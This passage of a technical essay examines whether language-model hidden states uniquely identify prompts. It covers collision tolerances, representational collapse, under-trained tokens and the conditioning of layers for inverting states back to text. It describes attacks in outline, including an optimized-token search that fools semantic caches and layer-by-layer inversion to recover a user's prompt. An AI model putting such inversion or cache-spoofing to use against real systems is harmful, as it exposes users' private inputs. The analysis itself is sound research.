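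### Tolerances below the size of rounding error

"No collisions" is a weak result if only nearly exact matches count as collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues counted two states as matching only if every entry agreed to within about 0.001%. In a model with 4,096 entries per state, a larger difference in just one entry makes two states count as distinct.

von Strauss counted a collision only if two states were identical bit for bit. He also counted near-collisions at tolerances of 0.000001, 0.0001 and 0.01. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, noticeable numbers appeared only at 0.01 and only in the early layers, and they were gone by the middle of the model. At the two tighter tolerances the rate was essentially zero throughout. With activations rounded to 16 levels, near-collisions persisted at all depths.

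He calls the unquantized runs "full precision", but they used bfloat16, which stores only seven bits of a number's fraction. Neighbouring bfloat16 values between 1 and 2 are therefore 0.0078 apart. Two states that differ in any entry with magnitude above about 0.0005 are more than 0.000001 apart, so using the tightest tolerance, 0.000001, is almost the same as testing for bit-for-bit equality.

A tolerance of 0.000001 for calling two prompts the same is small even for 32-bit numbers. If a state has 4,096 entries between 1 and 2, storing it in 32-bit format moves it by about 0.000002. Two computations of the same prompt could then differ by more than the tolerance.

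The smallest first-layer distance in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.001, appears to leave less room for error. If the entries are around 0.01 in size, rounding to bfloat16 moves each state by about 0.001, which is as large as the distance between the two prompts' states. Because this error is more than half that distance, correct recovery is no longer guaranteed. An error in a random direction would still usually leave the right state nearest.

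### What random sampling can miss

The distance between the hidden states of any two sampled prompts is an upper bound on the separation margin, which is the smallest such distance across all possible prompts. Sampling more pairs can only lower the observed minimum. Guaranteed recovery needs a lower bound on the margin, which sampling cannot provide.

The percentile margin is even further from the minimum. In a set of 100,000 prompts, about 1,000 have a neighbour closer than the 1% figure. von Strauss chose a percentile because the minimum is sensitive to outliers and numerical noise. That choice is sensible for comparing models, but his theorem about tolerable error uses the true minimum, and the outliers are the pairs that rounding would merge first.

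High dimension makes the absence of collisions unsurprising. The states may occupy far fewer dimensions than they have entries, but collisions would still be unlikely. For next-token continuations in GPT-2 Small, whose states have 768 entries, Nikolaou and colleagues estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 16 to 21, meaning that roughly that many numbers would locate a state within the group. For two random points in a 16-dimensional ball, the chance of being within a millionth of the radius of each other is at most $10^{-96}$, so a sample of 5 billion such pairs would almost certainly contain none that close. Real prompts, unlike random points, include near-duplicates, so the smallest distances in a sample mostly depend on which near-duplicates it happens to contain.

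The sample also doesn't rule out collisions among ordinary prompts. If the 5 billion pairs were independent, finding no collisions would put the collision rate below about 6 in 10 billion with 95% confidence. A service that handles 10 million prompts has 50 trillion pairs, so up to about 30,000 collisions would still be consistent with the test, though the theorem and the geometry make such a rate implausible.

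From the theorem and these tests, Bell draws the stronger conclusion that any system that logs, transmits or even quantizes hidden states is handling a "functionally lossless copy" of the user's input. That is reasonable for unrelated texts at ordinary precision, but the samples provide little evidence for it when prompts differ in a few unimportant tokens.

A released model may contain exact collisions that no sample of ordinary text would reveal. *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding*, a model page on Hugging Face, reports that three special tokens in the original base version of Llama 3 8B have weights of zero. These tokens mark the end of a turn and the beginning and end of a message header. If their embeddings are all exactly zero, prompts that differ only in which of the three they contain have identical hidden states at every layer and in any number format. This would be a real example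 of the shared embeddings that the uniqueness theorem treats as an exception. The page's repaired version gives all three tokens the average of the other embeddings, so they remain identical until further training separates them.

### Searching for close pairs on purpose

A directed search would start from one prompt and try to build a different one with nearly the same hidden state. It could swap, add or delete tokens, keep the changes that reduce the distance between the two states, and repeat this from many starting prompts. Each closer pair would lower the known upper bound on the margin. If many independent searches stopped at about the same distance, that would be some evidence that closer pairs are rare.

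*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) describes a search of this kind against *semantic caches*. Such a cache stores a service's earlier answers and reuses one when a new prompt is similar enough in meaning, which it judges by comparing embedding vectors of the whole prompts. The attack appends tokens to the attacker's prompt and adjusts them to make its vector more similar to the victim's. A second term in the objective favours natural-looking text. The two vectors only have to satisfy the cache's matching rule, which is much looser than near-equality. The attack could be adapted to minimize the distance between last-token states instead, but no study from 2026 appears to have done this.

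The most relevant work on a language model's own states is *TIDE* (2026), which compares chosen pairs of tokens in otherwise identical template sentences. It reports the average distance between their hidden states at each layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Pairs of numerals were close even at the last layer. Averages over sentences don't show the smallest distance, and the pairs came from a few selected categories. Still, *TIDE* covers one-token swaps, which the two large samples mostly lack.

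*TIDE* also derives a limit on how far apart a feed-forward network can move two nearby states. If the network magnifies any difference by at most a factor $L$, two states at distance $\delta$ produce outputs no more than $L\delta$ apart, however many parameters the network has. With $L = 10$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the outputs differ by at most 0.1. The same limit applies to a probe or a trained decoder. To give clearly different answers for two numerals whose states nearly coincide, either one has to magnify small differences strongly, which magnifies rounding errors in the same direction just as much.

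## Which prompts produce nearly identical hidden states?

The pairs of prompts most likely to have nearly identical hidden states are rare in large samples of ordinary text. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) described one family of such pairs in *Transformers need glasses!*, before anyone had proved uniqueness. They compared a long prompt with the same prompt plus one more copy of its last token. Under certain assumptions, the last-token states of the two prompts become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer. They called this *representational collapse*.

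### How averaging hides a token

Suppose that an attention step gives every position equal weight, that the token "1" contributes the value 1, and that the token "0" contributes the value 2. The average over any number of ones is 1. The average over $n$ ones and a single zero is

$$\frac{n \cdot 1 + 2}{n+1} = 1 + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The zero moves the average by $1/(n+1)$ of the gap between the two values. In bfloat16 the next number above 1 is about 1.0078, so anything between 1 and about 1.0039 rounds to 1. Once $n$ passes 255, the shift is below 0.0039, and the rounded average is the same whether or not the prompt contains a zero.

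The number of ones disappears much sooner. Adding another one to $n$ ones and a zero changes the average by only

$$\frac{1}{n+1} - \frac{1}{n+2} = \frac{1}{(n+1)(n+2)}$$

The averages for 15 and 16 ones already both round to 1.0625. Without a token of a different value, such as the zero or a start marker, the average would be exactly 1 for any number of ones.

This toy case omits the residual path, which adds the attention output to each position's own embedding. With that path included, if the zero comes last, the final position starts from the embedding of "0" instead of "1", and averaging doesn't dilute that difference. The last-token states of "1…10" and "1…11" can therefore stay well apart at any length.

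Real attention isn't uniform either. If the zero's attention score is 5 higher than those of the ones, it gets about 148 times as much weight as each of them, and its effect on the average stays above 0.0039 until there are about 38,000 ones. Later layers can also magnify a small difference if rounding hasn't already removed it.

### What the collapse theorems assume

In their proof, Barbero and colleagues follow the hidden state at the last position through the layers. Attention scores are bounded, so the weight on the extra token tends to zero as the prompt grows. They also assume that information about position fades to zero with distance, which makes the weights on the shared tokens equal in the limit. Both prompts end in the same token, so their residual paths start from the same vector. The two states therefore enter the next layer almost equal, and the same argument applies there.

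The weak point is the assumption about position, which Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, call "simply absent from any standard application of LLMs". Rotary encodings, for example, keep rotating queries and keys however far apart two tokens are. Barbero and colleagues themselves give an example of what can go wrong when the effect of position doesn't fade. If the scores alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 for one prompt and 0, 1, 0, 1 for the other, the attention weights differ by a total of about 0.92 out of a possible 2, however long the prompts are.

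Pasten and colleagues prove a related result that needs only bounded position encodings, which include rotary ones. For any fixed transformer and tolerance, there is a fraction such that two prompts of equal length ending in the same token produce outputs within that tolerance if they differ in less than that fraction of their tokens. The proof shows that the final position's vectors stay close after every layer. Because attention scores are bounded, no token can have more than a fixed multiple of another token's attention weight, so a small enough fraction of the tokens has little combined influence.

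This covers a zero hidden among many ones, but neither theorem says how long a prompt must be before a particular model has trouble.

Changing how attention assigns weights can prevent the dilution. One variant multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the prompt length $n$. A token whose score is 1 higher than the others' then gets $n$ times the weight of each other token, or about half the total at any length. Pasten and colleagues found that this variant made models' predictions markedly more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses another variant, which can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. It proves that, for some families of prompts, this variant keeps the distance between the states above a fixed value however long the prompts become.

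### Repeated digits in Gemma and Gemini

Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Google's open model Gemma 7B. They asked it to count the 1s in a string of 1s, repeated the request with an extra 1, and compared the last-layer states. The difference was near machine precision at about 50 digits. When they used random digits ending in either a single 1 or two 1s, the difference shrank more slowly with length. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well separated.

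They also tested Gemini 1.5, whose hidden states outsiders can't inspect. Asked for the last digit of "1…10", it started incorrectly answering "one" at about 300 digits. It did much better when asked for the first digit of "01…1". Chat systems usually add closing tokens after the user's text, so the prompt's last token is the same with or without the final zero, and the residual path doesn't protect the zero.

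Gemini's mistakes don't show that the zero was missing from its states. The zero's own position starts from the embedding of "0", so someone with the per-position states could have recovered it even when the model answered "one". Adding a hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1 helped considerably, perhaps because it made later positions attend more to the zero.

### Why a token's position matters

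At each layer, a token's information can stay at its own position through the residual path or move to any later position through attention. Early and late tokens therefore reach the last-token state by different numbers of routes. Barbero and colleagues use these routes to bound how strongly each token can affect that state. They call the resulting loss of sensitivity *over-squashing*, a term from research on graph neural networks.

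*Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) writes the bound compactly. If $x_i$ is the embedding at position $i$ and $y_n$ is the final last-token state, then

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert \le K\,(M_L \cdots M_2 M_1)_{n,i}$$

Each matrix $M_\ell$ combines the attention weights of layer $\ell$ with the residual path, and the product of these matrices sums over all routes from position $i$ to position $n$. The constant $K$ accounts for the feed-forward networks and normalization.

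In an example with three tokens, uniform attention, and equal contributions from attention and the residual path, the first, second and third tokens account for 32%, 24% and 44% of the total in the bound after two layers. After ten layers, they account for 90%, 8% and 2%. The third token's only path is to stay at its own position, and its share falls by a third at every layer. Barbero and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, only the first token matters in the limit of infinitely many layers.

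The bound treats attention weights as fixed and considers only tiny changes to an embedding. It is only an upper limit, so a large value doesn't mean that a token has a large effect. Trained models can show the opposite pattern. Pasten and colleagues gave models a string of 190 zeros and changed some of them to ones. Changes near the end affected the predicted next token most, and changes near the beginning had almost no effect. Barbero and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour recent tokens because those are usually the most useful for prediction.

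Trained models also limit how much positions mix. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied *attention sinks*, tokens that receive most of a head's attention although they carry little meaning. The sink is usually the start marker. In Llama 3.1 405B, 78% of heads gave it at least 0.8 of their attention on average, compared with 46% in the 8B model. In a Gemma 7B head they examined closely, the marker's value vector was very short, so attending to it changed the residual stream very little.

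Changing a single word in Gemma's prompt from "greatest" to "best" affected other positions much less with the start marker than without it. Attention sinks may therefore help keep the states at different positions distinct, but also leave a weaker trace of an early word in the last-token state. This would help someone recover the prompt from the states at every position, but not from the last state alone.

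### Do newer models still fail?

Newer models still make mistakes when copying repetitive text. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on strings well within their context limits. In one test, the researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 tokens up to a length of 1,000 tokens, then flipped some tokens at random. The models copied less accurately when more of the blocks remained intact.

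Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same three models and Qwen3.5 in *Copying Under Repetition*. The models copied random strings almost perfectly, but often stopped too early or too late when copying one letter repeated many times. When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters.

These failures can happen even when every position has a clearly different hidden state. Wen and colleagues argue that models copy partly by finding an earlier place where the last few tokens match and writing whatever came next. In a repetitive string, many places match, so a model can choose the wrong one.

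*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) shows that a model can give a wrong answer even when its hidden state contains the right one. When asked how often "apple" appeared in a list of ten, Llama-3.2-1B answered 8. But a linear probe, which predicts the count from a weighted sum of the state's entries, was almost perfectly accurate from the first layer onwards. Venkatesh traced the error to one feed-forward network late in the model, and disabling it changed the answer.

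The lists had only 3 to 15 words, so this result doesn't rule out collapse at 50 or 300 words. It does weaken any argument that infers merged hidden states from wrong answers. In Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, putting commas between the words corrected the answer, although the probe could already recover the count without the commas.

Guo and colleagues also prove that rounding can turn a near-collision into an exact one. A running sum of ones in bfloat16 stops at 256, because the format can't represent 257 and rounds it back to 256. They show that the sums inside attention can stop growing in the same way if they are added from left to right and rounded at every step. Beyond some length, adding another copy of the repeated token then leaves the last-token state exactly unchanged.

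For a transformer without position encodings, the proof guarantees this after at most $D \cdot 2^p$ repetitions, where $D$ is the number of layers and $p$ is the number of bits. With 32 layers, that is 8,192 repetitions at 8 bits and about 2.1 million at 16 bits. The theorem doesn't explain the failure on 300 b's, because it doesn't cover rotary encodings and because common attention software keeps these sums in 32-bit numbers.

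Models can avoid such failures even at low precision. Guo and colleagues trained small models to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters. Near that limit, a six-layer rotary model copied 97% of random strings but only 26% of strings made of one letter. A two-layer model that rotated the value vectors by position, instead of the queries and keys, copied all of them, even with simulated 8-bit inputs and weights in its linear layers. In the toy case, attention hid the count by averaging identical vectors. Rotating the values makes those vectors differ by position.

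Tokenization can also end a run of repeated characters with a different token. In one of OpenAI's tokenizers, 300 b's become 75 copies of "bbbb", while 302 b's become the same 75 tokens followed by "bb". Because the two prompts end in different tokens, the residual path helps separate their hidden states. Adding four b's instead of two gives 76 copies of "bbbb", which is harder to distinguish from the original 75.

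### Tokens with nearly identical embeddings

Two prompts can also have close hidden states when they differ only in tokens that the model has barely learned to distinguish. Developers usually build the vocabulary before training the model, often from different text, so some tokens hardly ever appear in training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) recounts how Rumbelow and Watkins found such *glitch tokens* in GPT-2 and GPT-3 in 2023. These tokens lay near the centre of the embedding space, and the models couldn't repeat them correctly. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that glitch tokens tend to cluster together and used this clustering to detect them.

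Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for under-trained tokens in many open models. They used the tokens' embeddings to rank candidates, then tested each candidate with repetitive prompts that would make a model very likely to produce an ordinary token. They counted a candidate as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% on every prompt. Typically 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary met this test.

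| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32,000 | 53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 |

The 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B form about 154,000 pairs. How many of those pairs have nearly equal hidden states depends on how the model stores its embeddings. Llama has separate tables for reading tokens and predicting them. A token that never appears in the training text gets no useful updates in the reading table, so its embedding stays short or shrinks towards zero. Two such embeddings are close together, but normalization can increase the distance between them. For example, (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are 0.014 apart, but 1.4 apart once both are scaled to length 1. If both embeddings are exactly zero, normalization can't separate them.

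Gemma uses the same table for input embeddings and output predictions. Training pushes the entries of unseen tokens in a shared direction because they are never the right prediction, so their embeddings may remain close even after normalization. This push also makes the model unlikely to output such a token, so failure to repeat it doesn't alone show that its hidden state resembles another token's. Land and Bartolo measured embeddings and output probabilities, but not distances between hidden states.

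*TIDE* compares the hidden states of token pairs and finds that they stay close through all but the last few layers. It attributes part of the problem to rare tokens, whose embeddings are short and noisy because they receive few updates. It proposes giving every layer a separate signal that depends only on which token is present, so that later layers don't have to rely on the original embedding.

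### How close states can still be unique

Collapse and uniqueness are compatible because the distance between two hidden states can approach zero without reaching it. In the toy case with 10,000 ones and a zero, adding another one changes the average by about $10^{-8}$. In exact arithmetic this difference distinguishes the two prompts, but in bfloat16 both averages round to 1. The uniqueness theorem covers prompts up to a fixed length, while the collapse theorems describe the limit as length grows.

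Someone trying to recover the prompt from only the last-token state may be unable to tell 50 ones from 51, but if they have the state at every position, they can count the states.

Token-by-token search also avoids most of the dilution, because it checks each token at that token's own position, where the residual path carries its embedding directly. Nikolaou and colleagues base their guarantee for this search on the margin between candidates for the next token. Long runs of ordinary tokens need not shrink that margin, but two tokens with nearly identical embeddings can, because the search has to choose between them at the same position after the same prefix.

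## How badly conditioned are the layers of a transformer?

Token-by-token search runs the model forwards. An attacker could instead run the layers backwards, from a late hidden state to the embeddings, and look up the nearest tokens only at the end. A small error in the stored hidden state can then grow at every layer, by an amount that depends on the singular values of that layer's Jacobian.

### Normalization

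*Layer normalization*, or LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. For a vector $x$ with mean zero and variance $s^2$, the output before any learned scaling is

$$y = \frac{x}{\sqrt{s^2+\varepsilon}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero. A small change at right angles to $x$ that keeps the mean at zero barely affects the variance, so normalization simply divides it by $\sqrt{s^2+\varepsilon}$. A change along $x$ makes the vector longer or shorter. This also changes the denominator, which cancels most of the effect. Compared with the other changes, rescaling is damped by the factor

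$$\frac{\varepsilon}{s^2+\varepsilon}$$

With $s^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, this factor is about 1/100,000, so the condition number is about 100,000 even if we ignore the mean. In exact arithmetic we could still recover the length of $x$, because doubling $x$ makes the output about 0.0004% longer. But rounding to bfloat16 can change each entry by up to 0.4%, so we can't recover the original length from the rounded output.

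LayerNorm loses the mean even in exact arithmetic. Adding the same number to every entry leaves the output unchanged, so the corresponding singular value is zero. *ReZero is All You Need* (2020) gives two vanishing singular values per token, one for the mean and one for the scale, but the second vanishes only because the paper's formula leaves out $\varepsilon$. Llama and many other recent models use RMSNorm, a simpler variant that doesn't subtract the mean and so loses only the scale.

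The damping depends strongly on the size of the vector. The condition number is only 11 when the entries are around 0.01, which makes $s^2$ 0.0001, but it rises to 10 million when the entries are around 10.

In most current models, however, normalization doesn't remove the length from the hidden state. The original transformer normalized the residual stream itself, but *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) explains that models now more commonly normalize only the copy that enters each attention step. The unnormalized vector continues along the residual stream. The length is lost where a model keeps only the normalized vector or something computed from it, as in a key-value cache. Even there, two tokens whose embeddings point in different directions remain distinguishable.

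### Attention

Suppose that each position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions, and that the values are just the inputs. The output $y_i$ is then the average of the first $i$ inputs. These averages determine the inputs, since

$$x_i = i\,y_i - (i-1)\,y_{i-1}$$

But the formula multiplies an error in $y_i$ by $i$. At position 1,000, an error of 0.001 in the average becomes an error of 1 in the recovered input. The condition number of this averaging step is at least $n$ for $n$ positions.

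The residual connection almost eliminates the problem. If the block adds each input to its average, as a transformer does, the condition number is at most 3 for any number of positions. Von Strauss cites earlier work showing that stacks of attention layers alone, without residual connections, can lose rank doubly exponentially with depth, meaning the vectors at different positions become nearly proportional to one another.

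Residual connections don't help if attention cancels what they carry. The first position attends only to itself, so if the values were the inputs with their signs reversed, it would output $x_1 - x_1 = 0$ and lose its content.

Real attention weights also depend on the inputs, which adds another source of sensitivity. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih show in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that this sensitivity has no upper limit. Suppose each vector is a single number, one input is 0, and the many others are split evenly between 10 and $-10$. The position with input 0 weights all the others equally, so its output is about 0. A small increase in its input shifts weight towards the 10s, and its output rises at a rate proportional to the variance of the inputs. That variance is about 100 here, and would be about 10,000 if the other inputs were 100 and $-100$.

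A function's *Lipschitz constant* is the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. Standard attention has an infinite Lipschitz constant on unrestricted inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that all existing upper bounds therefore require bounded inputs. In practice, normalization bounds them. When the input vectors have bounded norm, Castin and colleagues prove that the constant grows at most like $\sqrt{n}$ with prompt length $n$, with or without the causal mask.

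They also measured the local magnification on 2- to 100-token extracts from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In two versions of BERT, an older language model, and in an untrained GPT-2, the magnification grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$. At that rate, a prompt 50 times longer would be less than three times as sensitive, whereas the $\sqrt{n}$ bound allows a factor of about seven. The trained GPT-2 sometimes exceeded the $\sqrt{n}$ rate, apparently because its normalized vectors were larger in longer prompts.

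These bounds limit the largest singular value, but inversion depends mainly on the smallest. For example, a function that sends every input to zero has a Lipschitz constant of 0, the lowest possible, but can't be inverted. An upper bound on attention's Lipschitz constant is useful for inversion only when attention is combined with the residual connection and the bound is below 1.

### Inverting a residual block

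A residual block adds a computed branch $g$ to its input, so its output is $y = x + g(x)$. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues proved in *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) that such a block is invertible if the branch has a Lipschitz constant $L$ below 1. To recover $x$, they start from $x_0 = y$ and repeat

$$x_{k+1} = y - g(x_k)$$

Each step reduces the error to at most $L$ times its previous size. If $g(x) = 0.5x$ and $y = 1.5$, the first four guesses are 1.5, 0.75, 1.125 and 0.9375, which approach the correct answer of 1. Ten steps reduce the error a thousandfold when $L = 0.5$, but the same reduction can take 66 steps when $L = 0.9$.

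In practice, they needed only 5 to 20 steps to reconstruct small photographs without visible error. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) found that 10 to 20 steps were enough in most cases.

The same condition limits how much the block can distort distances. The branch can move two inputs towards or away from each other by at most $L$ times their distance, so the block multiplies that distance by a factor between $1-L$ and $1+L$. Its condition number is therefore at most

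$$\frac{1+L}{1-L}$$

At $L = 0.9$ this is 19. For 32 such blocks in a row, as many as Llama-3.1-8B has, the worst-case bound is $19^{32}$, or about $10^{41}$. This bound is far too loose to predict how much a real error grows, but if errors did grow that much, no number format could preserve the prompt.

The blocks reach the bound only if they all shrink the same direction and stretch the same other direction as much as they can. Suppose instead that one block divides the second of two numbers by 10, and the next divides the first by 10. Each has a condition number of 10, so the bound is their product, 100. But together they divide both numbers by 10, so the actual condition number is 1. A real error also may not point in the worst direction, and a Lipschitz constant covers every possible input, including many that no text produces.

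In the 2018 experiments, the photographs passed through 54 blocks, and each linear layer in a branch was capped at a factor of 0.9. With three such layers per branch, $L$ is at most about 0.73 and the worst-case bound for the whole network is about $10^{43}$, yet the inverse reconstructed the photographs almost perfectly.

Without the cap, networks of the same design could still be inverted after training on handwritten digits, but not after training on the photographs.

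A failed iteration doesn't prove that a block has no inverse. If $g(x) = 3x$, the block multiplies its input by 4, which is easy to undo, but the iteration diverges. Kim and colleagues tried to use the iteration to invert standard attention with a residual connection, with random weights and inputs where one vector was zero and the rest were random. The iteration failed, and they conclude that the block isn't invertible in practice, although they acknowledge that violating the condition on $L$ doesn't rule out an inverse. Their result shows that this method fails on inputs chosen to make attention very sensitive.

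They also built a transformer whose attention satisfies the condition, by comparing positions using distances instead of products and scaling the result down. On a small character-level language task, it needed 16 layers to match the test loss of an ordinary transformer with four. The need for extra layers may help explain why ordinary language models aren't designed to satisfy the condition.

### Exploding inverses

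Shrinkage can also accumulate across layers that are each mathematically invertible. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which each block multiplies a number by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. The inverse of a block subtracts the constant and multiplies by 10. After eight blocks, a starting value of 1 contributes only 0.00000001 to a total of about 0.137. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size are about 0.000000015 apart, so rounding can erase the contribution, and the inverse then magnifies the rounding error by $10^8$. Blocks that only add don't shrink anything, and their errors stayed small.

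The trained networks behaved similarly. An image classifier built from blocks that only add had a condition number of 72,000 and could still be inverted with a small reconstruction error. One built from blocks that also multiply had a smallest singular value of $1.9 \times 10^{-12}$ and a condition number of $8.6 \times 10^{14}$, and its computed inverse overflowed to infinity. The two classified test images about equally well, at 89.7% and 89.1%, so the failed inverse could not be detected from accuracy.

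Failure also depended on the input. An image-generating model reconstructed images like its training data to within 0.0001, but overflowed on every image of uniform random noise and on about a quarter of the images in a collection of photographs of places. So a condition number measured on one kind of text may not hold for another.

Training a network to classify images does not require its inverse to be stable, because the network can discard any detail that doesn't affect the label. Next-token prediction probably doesn't require this either, since much of a prompt's exact wording has little influence on what comes next.

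### Measured Jacobians of language models

The Jacobian of a layer over a whole prompt is too large to compute directly. For 1,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, it has about 17 trillion entries, so researchers measure parts of it. *Chaos in reason* (2026), for instance, computes exact Jacobians of the feed-forward and normalization steps one token at a time. It summarizes each Jacobian by its average squared singular value. The largest singular values dominate that average, so it can't show whether the step shrinks any direction almost to zero.

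The most relevant measurements are in Fernando and Guitchounts's *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026). They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through three models and computed the exact Jacobian of each block for the last token of each passage. The table gives the approximate condition numbers for Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns show how large the relative error could become after inverting a single block, calculated as the condition number times the typical relative error from rounding the block's output once.

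| Blocks | Condition number | Possible relative error from bfloat16 | Possible relative error from 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | $10^6$ | 1,500 | 0.02 |
| 5–19 | $10^2$ to $10^3$ | 0.15 to 1.5 | 0.000002 to 0.00002 |
| 20–31 | $10^5$ to $10^6$ | 150 to 1,500 | 0.002 to 0.02 |

A relative error above 1 means the error is longer than the vector being recovered. So in the worst direction, a bfloat16 copy is useless for undoing even one early or late block. A 32-bit copy would be precise enough to undo one block, but not necessarily several. OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B showed a similar pattern across depth. These figures are rough, and elsewhere the paper gives the range as 84 to about $10^5$.

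The guarantee for residual blocks does not help here, because the branches' $L$ either exceeds 1 or comes so close to 1 that the bound is useless. By the formula above, a block with a condition number of $10^6$ must have an $L$ of at least 0.999998, and even a condition number of 100 requires at least 0.98.

Fernando and Guitchounts trace the high condition numbers at both ends of the model to the smallest singular value, which collapses there while the largest stays comparatively stable from the middle onwards. This can happen even in the late blocks, where the residual connection contributes much more of the Jacobian than it does early on, because a branch only has to cancel the residual connection in one direction. For example, if a branch ignores the first of two numbers and subtracts 99.9% of the second, the block leaves the first unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.001, which gives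 it a condition number of 1,000.

A condition number doesn't show how many directions a block nearly erases. A block that nearly erases one direction out of 4,096 can have the same condition number as one that nearly erases half of them. In the first case, an attacker could invert the other 4,095 directions accurately and regularize the last.

The measurements also leave out most of what attention does. Fernando and Guitchounts passed each token's state through the block by itself, as if it were the whole prompt. Attention then gives all its weight to that one token, so the results don't reflect averaging over positions or how the attention weights change with the input. Conditioning in a real prompt could be better or worse.

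### Errors across many layers

Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of successive blocks to study them together, then computed the product's *effective rank*, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the squared singular values. The effective rank for all 32 blocks of Llama was 6.7, and they conclude that only about seven of 4,096 input directions "survive end-to-end".

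That claim is too strong if "survive" means that the directions can be recovered. A matrix with seven singular values of 1 and 4,089 of 0.001 has an effective rank of about 7.1, but its condition number is only 1,000, so a sufficiently precise copy of its output would preserve every direction. For Llama, the calculation also kept only the 512 largest singular values at each step, so it gives no information about the smallest ones, which matter most for inversion.

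The low effective rank shows that the model responds very unevenly to small changes. This unevenness comes largely from training, since OLMo's effective rank across all blocks fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards.

Part of the cause is a kind of distortion that *eigenvalues* don't reveal. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix scales the directions that it doesn't turn. The matrix

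$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1000 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has both eigenvalues equal to 1 but a condition number of about a million, because it adds 1,000 times the second number to the first. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed this kind of distortion from Llama's Jacobians and kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4.

They started that calculation from Jacobians averaged over the 1,000 passages. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues warn in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) that the singular values of an average can differ greatly from those of the individual Jacobians, and illustrate this with four open models. For example, if one Jacobian multiplies only the first of two numbers by 0.001 and another multiplies only the second by 0.001, each has a condition number of 1,000, but their average has a condition number of 1. The condition numbers in the table avoid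 this problem because they are medians over individual passages.

Ostrow and colleagues also convert singular values across many layers into average growth or shrinkage per layer, called a finite-time *Lyapunov exponent*. A direction that shrinks to a thousandth of its size over 16 layers shrinks by only about 35% per layer on average. Severe loss can therefore build up over the whole model without any single layer being badly conditioned, as long as the layers keep shrinking the same content.

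Fernando and Guitchounts found little sign of such coordination among the directions that blocks amplify most. In Llama, one block's strongest output directions matched the next block's strongest input directions no better than chance. They didn't report the same comparison for the weakest directions, so it is unclear whether losses in successive layers reinforce one another.

### Jacobians that measure something else

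Several papers analyse related matrices whose singular values don't describe the inversion of a hidden state. For example, *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) studies the branch without the residual connection. A branch that multiplies one coordinate by 0.999 and the other by $-0.999$ has a condition number of 1, but adding the residual connection changes the factors to 1.999 and 0.001, which gives a condition number of 1,999.

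*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "detached" Jacobians, which hold each nonlinear step fixed at its value for a particular input. The resulting matrix reproduces the model's output exactly for that input, and its dimensionality falls as layers accumulate. But holding normalization fixed turns it into division by a constant, so the calculation omits how normalization damps the vector's length.

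Work on "conditioning attention" often concerns derivatives with respect to the weights. Inverting a finished model depends on derivatives with respect to the input, because the weights are fixed. These can be very different. For example, if $y = wx$ with weight $w = 0.001$ and input $x = 1{,}000$, the derivative with respect to the weight is 1,000, but the derivative with respect to the input is 0.001. *Spectral Conditioning of Attention Improves Transformer Performance* (Saratchandran and Lucey, 2026) adds fixed corrections to the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (Saratchandran and Lucey, 2026) chooses better-conditioned starting values for the same matrices. Both methods aim to make training more stable. Better-conditioned weights might also make the hidden states easier to invert, but neither paper tests this.

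### From singular values to tokens

Real prompts don't use every direction that a Jacobian can shrink. Write $\delta$ for the difference between two token embeddings and $\delta_i$ for its component along the $i$th special input direction of a Jacobian $J$, with singular value $\sigma_i$. For small differences, the squared distance between the outputs is

$$\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,\delta_i^2$$

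A tiny $\sigma_i$ brings the two tokens close together only if nearly all of $\delta$ lies along directions that shrink. For example, if a matrix keeps the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 0.001, the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 1) stay 1 apart, but (1, 1) and (1, 2) end up 0.001 apart.

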